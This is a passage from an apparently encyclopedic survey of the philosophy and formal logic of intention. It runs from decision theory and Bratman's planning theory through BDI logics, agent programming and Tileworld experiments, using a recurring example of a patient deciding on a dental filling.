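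Bratman's *Intention, Practical Rationality, and Self-Governance* (2009) claims only that there is "normally" a reason of self-governance to be coherent, which helps with the ruler. A man who cannot revise his ambition does not govern himself in that matter, so he has no such reason to be coherent about it, and no reason to kill follows. John Brunero objects that the ruler may not know that his ambition is fixed. If he reflects carefully and then decides on the murder, he seems to be governing himself, and so to have the reason after all. Bratman could accept this and say that the reason is tiny compared with the reasons against killing. That result is tolerable, but it weakens the claim that the wide reading removes the problem.

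Jonathan Way has a less ambitious answer to Kolodny. As long as Ana intends to have the filling, she keeps Friday free, watches for buses and thinks about what to eat beforehand. All of this is wasted if she isn't going to book the appointment, even if her tooth is sound and she doesn't need the filling. But this answer makes incoherence look merely inefficient, and most people think it is worse than that.

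Others, including Gilbert Harman and Kieran Setiya, think the mistake is in her beliefs. If intending to have the filling involves believing that she will have it, and she believes she will have it only if she intends to ring, then she is committed to believing that she intends to ring. She doesn't intend to, so that belief would be false. But people can intend things they don't expect to achieve, as Davidson's man with the carbon copies does, and he would still be incoherent if he refused to press on the pen.

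### Uncertain and competing means

Often no means is necessary and none is certain to work. Ana could have the filling or take painkillers, and either might fail. Decision theorists handle such choices with expected utility, the value of an option's possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Where *p*(*o* | *a*) is the probability of outcome *o* given act *a*, and *u*(*o*) is the value of that outcome to the agent,

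*EU*(*a*) = Σ *p*(*o* | *a*) × *u*(*o*).

Suppose that a cure is worth 100 to Ana, and that continuing to ache without treatment is worth 0. The filling has a 0.9 probability of curing her, and painkillers have a 0.3 probability. Whether or not she is cured, the filling's fee and pain together subtract 20 from the value of the outcome, and taking painkillers subtracts 5.

| Option | Probability of cure | Value if cured | Value if not cured | Expected utility |
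|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filling | 0.9 | 80 | −20 | 70 |
| Painkillers | 0.3 | 95 | −5 | 25 |

The sum for the filling is 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × (−20) = 70. Ana should have the filling even if its chance of success is lower than she thinks, as long as it is above 0.45.

Under expected utility, unlike the all-or-nothing rule, Ana can be right to choose a treatment that might fail, and she should prefer a painless filling to a painful one. If a painless filling cost only 10, its expected utility would be 80. Ana can also use the formula to decide whether the end is worth pursuing, whereas means-end coherence allows her to give up the end without specifying when she should. If the filling cost 95, its expected utility would be −5, and if it were her only option she would do better to put up with the ache.

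But the utilities are the agent's own. If the ruler wants power badly and cares nothing for his rival's life, killing the rival may have the highest expected utility. The calculation identifies the best option by the ruler's standards but gives no grounds for criticizing them.

A case from Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter, recounted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, shows why probabilities matter even for a necessary means. An editor asks Professor Procrastinate to review a book. He ought to write the review and must accept the commission to do so, but if he accepts, he will very probably never write it. Suppose a finished review is worth 10, a broken promise is worth −5, and he has a 0.1 chance of finishing. Accepting then has an expected utility of −3.5, so he should decline. The equally qualified Professor Dispatch, with a 0.9 chance of finishing, gets 8.5 and should accept.

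Benjamin Kiesewetter resists this conclusion. Procrastinate *could* write the review. If he ought to accept and write it, but also ought to decline, he cannot do everything he ought to do. Kiesewetter holds instead that Procrastinate ought to accept and ought to write. The calculation treats Procrastinate's future conduct as a chance event, like the weather, although it is also up to him.

### Where the numbers come from

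Few people could say what a cure is worth to them on a scale of 100. Decision theorists recover such numbers from preferences, using what they call representation theorems. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published the proof of an early one in the second edition of *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1947), because they needed utilities to analyse games, in which each player's result depends on what the others choose. Their theorem concerns preferences between lotteries, which yield outcomes with known probabilities. They assumed, in effect, that the agent's preferences satisfy four axioms:

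- Completeness: given any two lotteries, she prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if she likes *A* at least as much as *B*, and *B* at least as much as *C*, then she likes *A* at least as much as *C*.
- Continuity: if she prefers *A* to *B* and *B* to *C*, then some lottery between *A* and *C* is exactly as good for her as *B*.
- Independence: if she prefers *A* to *B*, then she prefers a chance of *A* to the same chance of *B*, provided that she gets the same thing in both cases if the chance doesn't come off.

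If Ana's preferences satisfy the axioms, we can assign utilities to outcomes so that she always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The continuity axiom lets us measure these utilities. We assign 100 to the ache vanishing without treatment and 0 to its continuing without treatment. We then offer Ana a choice between a certain cure by filling and a lottery in which the ache vanishes without treatment with probability *p* and otherwise continues. If she is indifferent when *p* is 0.8, a cure by filling has a utility of 80 for her.

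The choice of 0 and 100 was arbitrary, as it is on a temperature scale. Adding 100 to every utility would give the filling 170 and the painkillers 125 without changing Ana's preferences. So only comparisons between differences in utility are meaningful, and the original figures of 70 and 25 do not mean that the filling is nearly three times as good.

In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), Leonard Savage dropped the assumption that probabilities are known. In his framework, an act assigns an outcome to each possible state of the world, such as a tooth being decayed or sound. His central axiom, the sure-thing principle, resembles independence. It requires an agent comparing two acts to ignore any state in which both have the same outcome. He also assumed that her ranking of outcomes doesn't depend on the state, and that which of two events she would rather bet on doesn't depend on the size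 of the prize. Other, more technical axioms ensure that the states can be divided as finely as the proof requires.

Savage could then recover probabilities from bets. Suppose someone draws one of ten numbered tickets, and Ana doesn't care which number she bets on. Each ticket then has a probability of 0.1 for her. If she is also indifferent between a bet that pays £50 if her tooth is decayed and a bet that pays £50 if the ticket is any number except ten, her probability of decay is 0.9. With the probabilities fixed, the utilities follow much as before.

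If Ana's preferences satisfy the axioms, she chooses *as if* she were maximising expected utility, but neither theorem implies that she calculates anything. She might choose the filling because her mother always did. If "utility" only summarises what she prefers, it is circular to say that she prefers the filling *because* it has a higher expected utility.

The theorems also don't identify a unique pair of beliefs and desires. An observer could say that Ana gives odds of 9 to 2 on decay instead of 9 to 1, provided he also doubled the value to her of every outcome in which her tooth is decayed. Her preferences would all stay the same. Savage's probabilities are unique only on the assumption that an outcome is worth the same amount in every state, and Ana's choices don't require the observer to assume that. This matters for the functional definition of an agent because, if choices were the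 only evidence about the roles of beliefs and desires, an observer couldn't determine which beliefs Ana has.

### Attitudes to risk

Some philosophers regard decision theory as simply the theory of means-end rationality under uncertainty. On this view, the axioms restrict how Ana pursues what she wants, but not what she may want. The completeness axiom is doubtful as a requirement of means-end rationality. Ana may have no preference between a job abroad and staying near her elderly father, yet not consider them equally good, and it is hard to see how this is a failure to suit means to ends.

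The harder dispute is about independence. Suppose a clinic allocates treatments by drawing one of a hundred tickets. Ana faces two separate choices, each between a cautious option and a bold one.

| Option | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice, cautious | Partial relief | Partial relief | Partial relief |
| First choice, bold | Partial relief | Full cure | No relief |
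| Second choice, cautious | No relief | Partial relief | Partial relief |
| Second choice, bold | No relief | Full cure | No relief |

This is a medical version of a problem that the economist Maurice Allais published in 1953. Many people are cautious in the first choice and bold in the second. No assignment of utilities fits that pattern. If the utility of no relief is set at 0, the first preference requires 0.11 × *u*(partial) to be greater than 0.10 × *u*(cure), and the second requires it to be smaller.

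Savage would tell Ana that in each choice, tickets 1–89 bring the same result whichever option she takes, so she should ignore them, which makes the two choices identical. Ana can reply that she cares about being guaranteed some relief, and only the cautious option in the first choice guarantees it.

In *Risk and Rationality* (2013), Lara Buchak argues that this reply can be perfectly rational. Two people with the same ends may differ in how much weight they give to the worst that could happen, and means-end rationality does not settle how much weight is right. For an act with two possible outcomes, her formula is

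*u*(worse) + *r*(*p*) × (*u*(better) − *u*(worse)),

where *p* is the probability of the better outcome and *r* represents the agent's attitude to risk. If *r*(*p*) = *p*, the result is ordinary expected utility. A cautious agent might have *r*(*p*) = *p*². The filling would then score −20 + 0.81 × 100 = 61, and the painkillers −5 + 0.09 × 100 = 4. Applied to the tickets, with partial relief worth 60 and a cure 100, the same attitude gives the cautious option 60 against 59.2 in the first choice, and 0.73 against 1 in the second. So this Ana is cautious first and bold second, with the same utilities throughout.

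Defenders of expected utility have tried to describe the outcomes more finely. If Ana gives up certain relief and then draws ticket 100, she will feel foolish as well as being in pain, which is worse than pain alone. Under this description, her preferences satisfy independence. But a theorist who may always redescribe outcomes this way can make any preferences satisfy the axioms, so the axioms would rule nothing out. Broome concludes that rationality has to limit which differences between outcomes an agent may care about. This is a reasonable way to give the axioms content, but it restricts what people may want, so it goes beyond means-end rationality.

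A better defence of independence is based on choices made over time. Suppose the clinic first announces whether the ticket is one of the first 89. If it isn't, Ana faces the same decision in both of the original choices, between certain partial relief and a gamble on a full cure. If she considers only what can still happen, she will decide the same way in both, so in one of them she will go against what she preferred before the announcement. She might even have paid the clinic beforehand to stop her from switching, which is a cost by her own standards. Violating independence therefore has a practical disadvantage, but only for an agent who cannot decide on an option before the announcement and then stick to it.

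### Reasons behind preferences

Standard decision theory takes Ana's preferences as given. In *A reason-based theory of rational choice* (2013), Franz Dietrich and Christian List try to explain where preferences come from. They start from the properties of the options, such as being painful or having a lasting effect. At any time, only some of these properties motivate the agent. A "weighing relation" ranks combinations of properties, and the agent prefers the option whose motivating properties form the higher-ranked combination.

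Let *M* be the set of properties that motivate Ana, and let *P*(*x*) be the set of properties that option *x* has. She likes *x* at least as much as *y* exactly when the weighing relation ranks *P*(*x*) ∩ *M* at least as high as *P*(*y*) ∩ *M*. Suppose the filling is painful and lasting, and the painkillers are neither. At first, only pain motivates her. The filling then counts as {painful} and the painkillers as the empty set, which she ranks higher, so she prefers the painkillers. After a week of bad nights, she also begins to care whether the relief lasts. The filling now counts as {painful, lasting}, and if she ranks that combination above the empty set, she prefers the filling.

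Standard rational choice theory usually explains a change of preference between options by new information. In *Where do preferences come from?*, Dietrich and List (2010) allow preferences to change because new properties of the alternatives become salient. For example, Ana's preference between two treatments can change even though she has learned nothing new about either one and her weighing relation, which ranks combinations of properties, has stayed the same.

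Dietrich and List later extended the model to context-dependent choices in *Reason-based choice and context-dependence* (2016). Different properties may motivate an agent in different contexts, or she may care about a property that an option has only in relation to the context. For example, Ana might never take the largest slice of cake on a plate because she thinks it rude. From a small, a medium and a large slice, she takes the medium one. If somebody else has already taken the large slice, she takes the small one. Her choices look inconsistent if we describe the slices only by size, since the medium slice was available both times, but they make sense once we include "largest on the plate" among the properties that motivate her.

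The model gives a more informative answer to the problem of describing outcomes, because it ties the relevant differences to what motivates the agent. But it can be abused in the same way, since a theorist who could add a new motivating property for every choice could explain anything. In *Reason-Based Rationalization*, Dietrich and List (2013) work out what patterns of choice the model implies, which makes it possible to test a particular version of it. The model doesn't resolve the dispute between Nagel and the Humeans, because it doesn't settle how a property comes to motivate anyone.

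### Ranking without settling

Expected utility theory and Dietrich and List's model both produce a ranking of options. Suppose that on Monday morning Ana ranks the filling above the painkillers, and at lunchtime she decides to have it. Her probabilities, utilities and motivating reasons can all stay the same. Both models then represent her the same way before and after the decision, although she has now settled on the filling.

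The omission is most obvious when options tie. If appointments at nine and ten have the same expected utility, Ana may choose ten, change to nine, and change back without taking a lower-ranked option. A theorist can give her a reason to stop by including the effort of ringing the surgery each time. But if changing took no effort, the ranking would give her no reason to stop.

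## Intentions as commitments over time

At lunchtime on Monday, Ana decides to have the filling on Friday, although she still ranks the treatments as she did that morning. Michael Bratman explained what changes in such a case in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), the main statement of his planning theory. In a passage quoted in lecture slides by Wooldridge, Parsons and colleagues (2017), he says that his desire to play basketball this afternoon has to compete with his other desires, but "once I intend to play basketball this afternoon, the matter is settled".

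### Bratman's planning theory

Bratman argued that people need to settle matters in advance because they have little time to think when it is time to act, and because their actions have to fit together and fit with what other people do.

Ana's intention leaves her with problems to solve, because on Monday she has settled on the filling and the day but not on a time, a bus or what to tell her manager. Bratman calls such a plan partial, and she completes it as Friday approaches. Meyer, Broersen and Herzig (2015), in *BDI Logics*, give the example of somebody who decides in autumn to visit Paris in spring and only later chooses the weekend, the hotel and the train.

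The intention also rules out options. If a colleague suggests a meeting at ten on Friday, Ana doesn't need to weigh it against the filling, because she can't do both. Bratman requires that she be able to do everything she intends in a world where her beliefs are true. He has to apply this carefully, since some beliefs depend on intentions. On Monday morning Ana believes she will be at her desk at ten on Friday, as she is every week. The filling conflicts with that belief, but the belief will change as soon as she decides to go, so it doesn't count against going. Deciding to go won't change her belief that the surgery shuts at noon on Fridays, so she can't rationally intend to have the filling there at two.

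Finally, the intention resists reconsideration. Ana normally reconsiders only if something relevant changes, because working out her best course of action afresh every hour would leave her little time for anything else. Whether she is right to do so depends on how well the habit serves her over time, and even a good habit will occasionally make her miss a better option.

This stability has limits, which matter for Kavka's toxin puzzle. On Friday morning Ana dreads the needle, and staying at home looks better than going. Bratman thinks she can rationally keep to her plan, partly because on Saturday she would regret having abandoned it. Someone who has planned to drink Kavka's toxin has no such reason to keep to the plan. By the time she is due to drink it, she either has the million dollars or doesn't, and she will never regret not drinking it. Bratman therefore agrees with Kavka, against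 Gauthier, that having planned to drink the toxin does not make drinking it rational.

### The two video games

Bratman's demand for consistency led him to reject the seemingly obvious view that anyone who does something intentionally also intended to do it. He called this the Simple View and argued against it with a case about video games.

An ambidextrous player plays two games at once, one with each hand. In each game he has to hit a target with a missile, and hitting either target wins a prize. But the games are linked, so if he is about to hit both targets, both games shut down and he hits neither. He knows this, but since each target is hard to hit, he decides the risk of a shutdown is worth taking and shoots at both. He hits the left-hand target in just the way he was trying to.

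He hit that target intentionally, because he wanted to hit it, tried to, and succeeded through skill. On the Simple View, it follows that he intended to hit it. But he was trying for the right-hand target in the same way, so he must have intended to hit that one too. He would then have had two intentions that he knew he could not carry out together, which is irrational by Bratman's standard. Yet shooting at both targets was sensible. Bratman concluded that the player intended neither hit. The player instead had some other intention, such as to shoot at each target, and that kind of intention can be enough to make a hit intentional.

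Hugh McCann replied that if the player can rationally *try* to hit each of two targets when he knows he can't hit both, it is unclear why he can't rationally *intend* to hit each. Bratman can answer that other plans have to fit around what a person intends. If the player intended to hit the left-hand target, he could promise a friend the prize for hitting it, but he is in no position to promise either prize. This answer is strong where plans reach days ahead, as Ana's do, but weaker for the player's next two seconds, in which he has no further plans to make.

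### Cohen and Levesque's logic

In *Intention is Choice with Commitment*, Cohen and Levesque (1990) expressed much of Bratman's informal theory of intention in formal logic by stating exactly when an agent may drop a goal. They define intention in terms of belief, goals, time and action. Meyer and colleagues call this surprising because Bratman had argued that intention cannot be reduced to other states.

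The logic describes possible courses of events, each with one past and one future. In the slightly simplified version that Meyer and colleagues give, the main operators are:

- Bel *p*: *p* is true in every course of events that is compatible with Ana's beliefs;
- Goal *p*: *p* is true in every course of events that she has chosen from among those;
- ◇*p*: *p* is true now or at some later time;
- □*p*: *p* is true now and at every later time.

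Let *p* be the statement that Ana's bad tooth has a filling. On Monday, some of the courses of events she considers possible include a filling and others don't. She has chosen ones that do, so Goal ◇*p* is true of her.

This logic idealizes belief. Ana's beliefs never contradict each other, she is never mistaken about what she believes, and she believes everything that follows from her beliefs. Oddly, Bel *p* also implies Goal *p*, because she chooses only among courses of events that she considers possible. If she is certain that it will rain on Friday, then rain on Friday is one of her goals, and so is the pain she foresees. Sadek proposed a weaker link, which requires only that an agent's goals be compatible with her beliefs.

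Cohen and Levesque build up to intention in stages. The first is an achievement goal:

AGoal *p* = Goal ◇*p* ∧ Bel ¬*p*

Ana has chosen that her tooth will have a filling at some time, and she believes that it doesn't have one yet. A persistent goal is an achievement goal that she keeps for long enough, where U means "until":

PGoal *p* = AGoal *p* ∧ (AGoal *p* U (Bel *p* ∨ Bel □¬*p*))

She keeps the goal until she believes either that the tooth has a filling or that it never will. If a colleague tells her a horror story about dentists on Tuesday, she still has the goal on Wednesday. She can drop it on Friday, when the dentist shows her the finished filling, or if the dentist says that the tooth has to come out.

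Whether Ana has a persistent goal on Monday therefore depends on what she does later in the week. If she loses interest on Thursday for no reason, the formula was already false on Monday, however firmly she had made up her mind. Most people would say instead that she intended to have the filling and gave up too easily.

An intention is a persistent goal that the agent expects to achieve by her own act:

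Intend *p* = PGoal *p* ∧ Bel ◇∃*a* Happ(*a*, *p*)

Happ(*a*, *p*) means that Ana does *a* and that *p* is true as soon as she finishes. This clause separates intending from hoping. Ana may have a persistent goal that her father's operation will go well, but she doesn't expect to bring that about, so she doesn't intend it.

Suppose now that the ache turns out on Thursday to come from her sinus, and clears up. The tooth has no filling, but it could still have one, so on the definition above Ana has to keep her goal. Cohen and Levesque therefore allow an escape condition *q*:

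PGoal(*p*, *q*) = AGoal *p* ∧ (AGoal *p* U (Bel *p* ∨ Bel □¬*p* ∨ *q*))

If *q* is "the ache has gone", Ana can cancel. Meyer and colleagues point out that such a general condition makes it hard to go beyond specific cases. The condition also needs some limit, because if *q* could be "Ana would rather stay in bed", nearly everyone would count as committed to nearly everything they want.

The logic gives the same result as Bratman's account of the two video games. The player is certain that he won't hit both targets, so no course of events that he considers possible includes both hits. He therefore cannot have both hits as goals, let alone intend them.

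### Repairs to the definition

The last clause of the definition requires *p* to be true as soon as Ana's own act is over. This fits her appointment badly, because the dentist does the filling. Ringing the surgery would not meet the requirement, though sitting through the drilling barely would. Sadek and Bretier noticed that the clause is too strong for cooperation. In their version, Ana's act can trigger somebody else's, as long as *p* is true at some time afterwards.

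They also discussed a much stronger commitment, in which an agent is prepared to use every means she believes would work. Critics objected that a traveller with this commitment might have to steal a car during a train strike. In another amendment, Lorini and Herzig added attempts to the logic, since an intention normally makes an agent try but doesn't guarantee success.

Herzig and Longin changed Cohen and Levesque's definition of an achievement goal by requiring the agent to aim at *believing* that *p* is true. On the original definition, Ana can have the goal that her letter reaches a cousin who never replies, even if she believes she will never find out whether it arrived and so expects never to be able to drop the goal as achieved. Herzig and Longin thought that an intention is meant to be dropped at some stage. But people do intend things they will never find out about. For example,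 someone who writes a will leaving her house to her niece intends the niece to have it.

Munindar Singh raised more serious problems in 1992, and Creel, Menzel and Ioerger try to solve them in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*. One problem comes from Cohen and Levesque's assumption that nobody keeps a goal forever. Suppose Ana has a persistent goal of winning the lottery, is never wrong when she believes she has won, and never comes to believe that winning is impossible. She must eventually drop the goal, but she can drop it only if she believes she has won, and in that case she has won. It follows that she will win, even if she never buys a ticket.

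Creel and colleagues respond by assuming that agents don't put things off forever, so Ana must eventually do something she expects will make her win. She then buys a ticket, but if the original assumption is kept, the logic still guarantees that she wins. A defender could say that the unrealistic premise is Ana's optimism, since most people who never win eventually conclude that they never will. Even so, a proof about intentions shouldn't imply that someone will win the lottery because she refuses to give up.

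Singh's other two problems concern the timing of acts. Cohen and Levesque treat an intention to ring the surgery as a persistent goal of having just rung it. Once Ana has rung and found the line engaged, she has just rung, so she can no longer have that goal. On their account, if she redials at once, she isn't doing it intentionally. Creel and colleagues solve this by attaching an expected outcome to the act. Ana's goal is then to have rung *and got through*, which she still hasn't done after the first call.

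The remaining problem is that Cohen and Levesque's full definition requires Ana to bring about her goal immediately after believing that she is about to do so. If fulfilling an intention takes several acts, she must know the whole sequence before she starts. But she may intend to have the filling and to buy Ben a present without knowing which errand she will run first. Creel and colleagues distinguish a weak intention, a commitment to bring something about, from a strong one, which adds the belief that what she is now doing will bring it about. Ana can have both weak intentions all week and form the strong ones as opportunities arise.

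This solution has a drawback. Cohen and Levesque had used the requirement that Singh criticised to deal with a deviant case from Roderick Chisholm. A man driving to his uncle's house to kill him is so agitated that he runs over a pedestrian, who happens to be the uncle. He didn't believe that he was about to kill anyone, so on the full definition he has not done what he intended. Under the revised theory he fulfils his weak intention by accident, though he never had a strong intention to kill his uncle in that way.

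### Rao and Georgeff's branching futures

Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, stay closer to Bratman by treating intention as a basic state alongside belief and goal. They also represent time differently, making each possible world a tree with one past and many futures. The branches are the courses of action open to the agent.

This lets them separate what Ana doesn't know from what she can choose. If she is unsure whether the ache comes from decay or her sinus, two worlds are compatible with her beliefs. Each world has three branches, depending on whether she has the filling, takes painkillers or does nothing. Her goals rule out the branches she doesn't want to follow, such as doing nothing, and her intentions then rule out painkillers, which leaves the filling. So she intends only what is among her goals, and her goals include only what she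 believes she can achieve. She can believe something is inevitable without having it as a goal. Rao and Georgeff's example is a patient who expects a filling to hurt.

*Deliberation and its Role in the Formation of Intentions* (Rao and Georgeff, 2013) adds probabilities and payoffs to the branching worlds. Its example is a politician who can defend his seat in the House of Representatives, stand for the Senate, or retire. He believes retirement is possible but doesn't seriously consider it, so that branch is missing from his goal worlds. He assigns probabilities to the worlds and payoffs to the remaining branches, and intends the course of action with the highest expected payoff. Ana's earlier calculation works the same way. The filling is worth 70 and painkillers 25, so she cuts the painkillers branch and can then plan around the filling without repeating the calculation.

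Because Rao and Georgeff take intention as basic, they can also define agents who differ in how long they keep an intention. Let A mean "on every branch from now" and E "on at least one branch from now", and let *r* stand for A◇*p*, the statement that *p* will come true whichever branch the agent follows.

Blind: Intend *r* → A(Intend *r* U Bel *p*)

Single-minded: Intend *r* → A(Intend *r* U (Bel *p* ∨ ¬Bel E◇*p*))

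Open-minded: Intend *r* → A(Intend *r* U (Bel *p* ∨ ¬Goal E◇*p*))

The table shows what each kind of agent does if she intends to have a filling at a particular surgery and either of two things happens before Friday.

| Agent | Keeps the intention until | The surgery closes for good | She no longer wants the filling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | She believes she has succeeded | Keeps it | Keeps it |
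| Single-minded | She believes she has succeeded, or stops believing that she can | Drops it | Keeps it |
| Open-minded | She believes she has succeeded, or it stops being one of her goals | Drops it | Drops it |

The open-minded agent drops the intention when the surgery closes because agents in this logic only have goals they believe they can achieve. The single-minded agent resembles Cohen and Levesque's but gives up more readily. A single-minded Ana can drop her intention if she hears a rumour that the surgery has closed and no longer knows what to believe. In Cohen and Levesque's model, she has to keep her goal until she believes that the filling will *never* happen.

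Rao and Georgeff also consider an axiom that on every branch an agent eventually drops each of her intentions. Combined with blind commitment, this axiom has a strange result, as it did in Singh's lottery case. A blindly committed agent drops an intention only when she believes she has succeeded, so on every branch she must eventually believe she has succeeded. If Ana is blindly committed and the surgery has closed for good, she will eventually believe this falsely.

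Branching time does help with the Little Nell problem. Nell is in mortal danger and a hero intends to rescue her. He is confident that he does what he intends, so he concludes that she will be safe. He then drops the intention, because there is no need to rescue somebody who will be safe anyway. In Rao and Georgeff's logic, he believes that she will be safe on some branches, but that on others he walks away and she dies, so he has no reason to drop his intention. Cohen and Levesque avoid the puzzle differently. Under their definition without an escape condition, the hero has to keep his goal until he believes either that Nell is already safe or that she never will be, so believing that she will be safe later doesn't allow him to drop it.

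Some of Rao and Georgeff's other axioms are harder to accept. One implies that if Ana intends to do a simple act next, she does it. Meyer and colleagues find this too strict, since she might reasonably postpone the act.

### KARO

Later logicians changed what the operators apply to. In KARO (knowledge, abilities, results and opportunities), an agent can perform acts that alter her own state of mind. She can revise a belief, add an act to her agenda by committing to it, or remove it by uncommitting.

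An agent can commit to an act only if she knows that she is able to do it, that she has the opportunity, and that its result is one of her goals. In KARO, a goal is something she desires that isn't true yet and that some sequence of her acts would bring about. As long as all these conditions hold, she can't uncommit. So once Ana has put the filling on her agenda, it stays there until she has had it, stops wanting it or learns that she can't have it. Whether she can remove it depends on her state at the time, not on what she will do on Thursday. Meyer and colleagues regard this as a more computable way to represent persistence. A drawback is that Ana can never change her mind on a whim, as real people often do.

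### From beliefs and goals to a running program

Programmers have been building software on the belief-desire-intention model since the 1980s, beginning with systems such as the Procedural Reasoning System. de Silva, Meneguzzi and Logan, in *BDI Agent Architectures*, describe the cycle that most of these programs follow. A programmer gives the program some initial beliefs and a library of plan-rules. Each rule names an event that triggers it, the beliefs under which it applies, and a series of steps. The program then repeats the following cycle:

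1. It adds new events to a queue, including messages, observations and subgoals from the previous round.
2. It updates its beliefs to match what it has observed.
3. It finds a plan-rule for a new event and adopts the plan, either as a new intention or as part of an existing one.
4. It carries out the next step of one intention.

Suppose a program manages Ana's appointments. She reports a toothache, and a rule for toothaches applies because the program believes she has a dentist. The rule's steps are to book a visit, enter it in her diary and arrange her journey. Arranging the journey is a subgoal, so the program doesn't look for a way to do it until it reaches that step. If it then believes the buses are running, it looks up a bus. If it believes the drivers are on strike, a different rule applies and it orders a taxi.

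An intention in such a program is a stack of partly completed plans. This reproduces the way a vague plan becomes more precise, which is part of Bratman's theory but is missing from Cohen and Levesque's logic. But many of the programming languages handle commitment less well than the logic does. In Jason, for example, a goal is usually an instruction to do something, not a description of a result, and no change in the program's beliefs will make it drop such a goal. If Ana books the visit herself, the program may book a second one unless its programmer anticipated this. In languages such as GOAL, a goal describes a result, and the program drops the goal once it believes the result has been achieved. Meyer and colleagues report a close match between GOAL and Cohen and Levesque's logic, but even GOAL cannot express the persistence of intentions.

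### Bold and cautious agents

A programmer also has to decide how often a program should reconsider its intentions. Kinny and Georgeff (1991) studied this experimentally in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, using a simplified version of Tileworld. The original Tileworld, which Pollack and Ringuette (1990) designed and described in *Introducing the Tileworld*, simulates a robot in a changing and unpredictable environment. Experimenters can adjust the settings of both the robot and the environment.

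In Kinny and Georgeff's version, holes appear at random on a grid and disappear after a while. Each hole is worth points, which the robot collects by reaching it before it disappears. Kinny and Georgeff measured a robot's effectiveness by dividing its score by the total points available. A bold robot carried out its whole plan before considering another, and a cautious one reconsidered after every step. Planning took time, and the world kept changing meanwhile, at a rate they varied.

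Bold robots did better when the world changed slowly, because cautious ones spent time re-examining plans that were still good. When the world changed fast, cautious robots did better, because bold ones kept walking towards holes that had vanished and ignored new ones that opened beside them. Later experiments in a fuller version of Tileworld replicated and extended these findings.

The results support Bratman's view that whether to reconsider is a question about habits and their drawbacks, and they show that the answer depends on the agent's surroundings. They also explain why neither a blind nor an open-minded agent is always more rational. But success is easy to measure in a world where only points matter. Ana would have to weigh an hour of worrying about the dentist against the small chance of finding a better treatment, without a score for either.

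### Changing intentions when beliefs change

The rules for dropping an intention don't determine what else an agent should change when she drops it. In *BDI logics for BDI architectures*, Herzig, Lorini and colleagues (2017) list this among the problems that remained after three decades of work. Few logics dealt with revising intentions, and few connected intention with planning or belief change. The logics and the software had also developed separately, with little benefit to either, and there was no agreed logic of intention.

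Herzig and colleagues also point out that few logics allow for conflicting desires. Suppose Ana wants to go to the dentist and also wants not to go. If desires worked like Cohen and Levesque's goals, she would both go and not go in every course of events she has chosen, which is impossible. Logicians usually avoid this problem by modelling only the desires that an agent has already selected as goals. Those desires are consistent, but the model leaves out the conflict Ana had to resolve when deciding whether to go.

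Intentions are difficult to revise because some beliefs depend on them. Suppose Ana intends to have dental work and has turned down dinner at Ben's on Friday because she expects her mouth to be sore. On Thursday the surgery rings to say that the dentist is ill, so she drops the intention. She should also stop believing that her mouth will be sore, so that she can accept the invitation, but she should still believe that Ben is cooking. Under standard theories of belief revision, she should give up as few beliefs as possible, so she could keep both, since the news about the dentist doesn't strictly contradict either.

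In 2007, Wiebe van der Hoek, Wojciech Jamroga and Michael Wooldridge dealt with this by distinguishing two kinds of belief. Strong beliefs are about how things are whether or not the agent's plans succeed, and weak beliefs are those she adds by assuming her plans will succeed. Ana strongly believes that Ben is cooking and weakly believes that her mouth will be sore. When she gives up an intention, she works out her weak beliefs again from the intentions she still has.

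In 2009, Yoav Shoham took a similar approach. He proposed treating beliefs and intentions as two databases that support a planning program, and asked what keeps them consistent. In the basic version, an intention is an act assigned to a specific time. The agent can't intend two acts for the same time or an act whose preconditions she believes will be false, and she believes that the acts she intends will have their usual results. New information can force her to drop an intention and, with it, the beliefs that depended on it.

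These proposals explain what Ana should stop believing, but they are less helpful about which intention she should drop. If she learns that the buses aren't running on Friday, she should drop the intention to take the bus and keep the intention to get the filling, because she was taking the bus only to get there. A list of dated acts doesn't record that one act is a means to the other. The software's stacks of plans do record this, and the logicians could have borrowed that structure from the programmers.

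### Intentions that take shape during the act

All these models represent an intention as something with definite content that the agent adopts and later carries out. In *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987), the anthropologist Lucy Suchman objected that people use plans more loosely. A canoeist may plan a route through a set of rapids, but once she is in the water she responds to the current. The plan mainly helps her get into a good position to do so.

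Bratman's partial plans answer the objection in part. Ana's dentist intends to remove the decay but finds out how far it goes only by drilling. She can start without deciding the shape of the hole, just as Ana hasn't decided on Monday which bus to take, and her aim stays the same as she drills.

This description is harder to apply to a pianist improvising a solo. She plays a phrase, likes it, and decides to build the rest of the solo around it. She repeats the phrase intentionally, but the repetition doesn't carry out any plan she had a minute earlier. A defender of the planning theory can say she intended all along to play a good solo. That may be true, but she would have had the same intention if she had played something different. In Cohen and Levesque's logic, her persistent goal needs a statement *p* that she can already believe to be false when she sits down to play. "The solo is good"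 would do, but no statement about this phrase would, because she hadn't thought of it yet.

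## Telling intended effects from side effects

Ana is certain that her filling will hurt, but her behaviour shows that she doesn't intend the pain. She asks for a stronger anaesthetic, and she would accept a painless filling if the dentist offered one. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) quotes a test that fits her case, under which an agent intends the effects without which she would consider her act a failure.

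Logicians have found it hard to model the difference between intended effects and side effects. According to *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), Yoav Shoham and Kevin Leyton-Brown called the attempt to define intention formally "the road to hell".

### Why possible worlds make Ana intend the pain

Most logics of intention use possible worlds, which are complete ways things might be. A model assigns Ana a set *C* of worlds in which everything goes as she intends. She intends *p* if and only if *p* is true in every world in *C*.

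If *C* contains only worlds that Ana believes possible, the filling hurts in all of them, so she intends the pain. She also intends everything that follows logically from her having a filling, such as that somebody has one, and every logical truth, such as that Friday will be either wet or not wet.

A theorist can excuse the same flaw in a logic of belief as an idealisation, because a perfect reasoner would work out all the consequences of her beliefs. Khaitovich and Özgün (2025) point out in *Hyperintensional Intention* that this excuse doesn't work for intention. Ana won't come to intend the pain, however well she reasons.

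Rao and Georgeff avoid part of the problem by letting *C* include worlds that Ana doesn't believe possible, such as one with a painless filling, so she can intend the filling without intending the pain. But she still intends every logical consequence of what she intends, and it is odd to explain her attitude to a painful filling by referring to a painless one she has ruled out.

### Seeing to it that something happens

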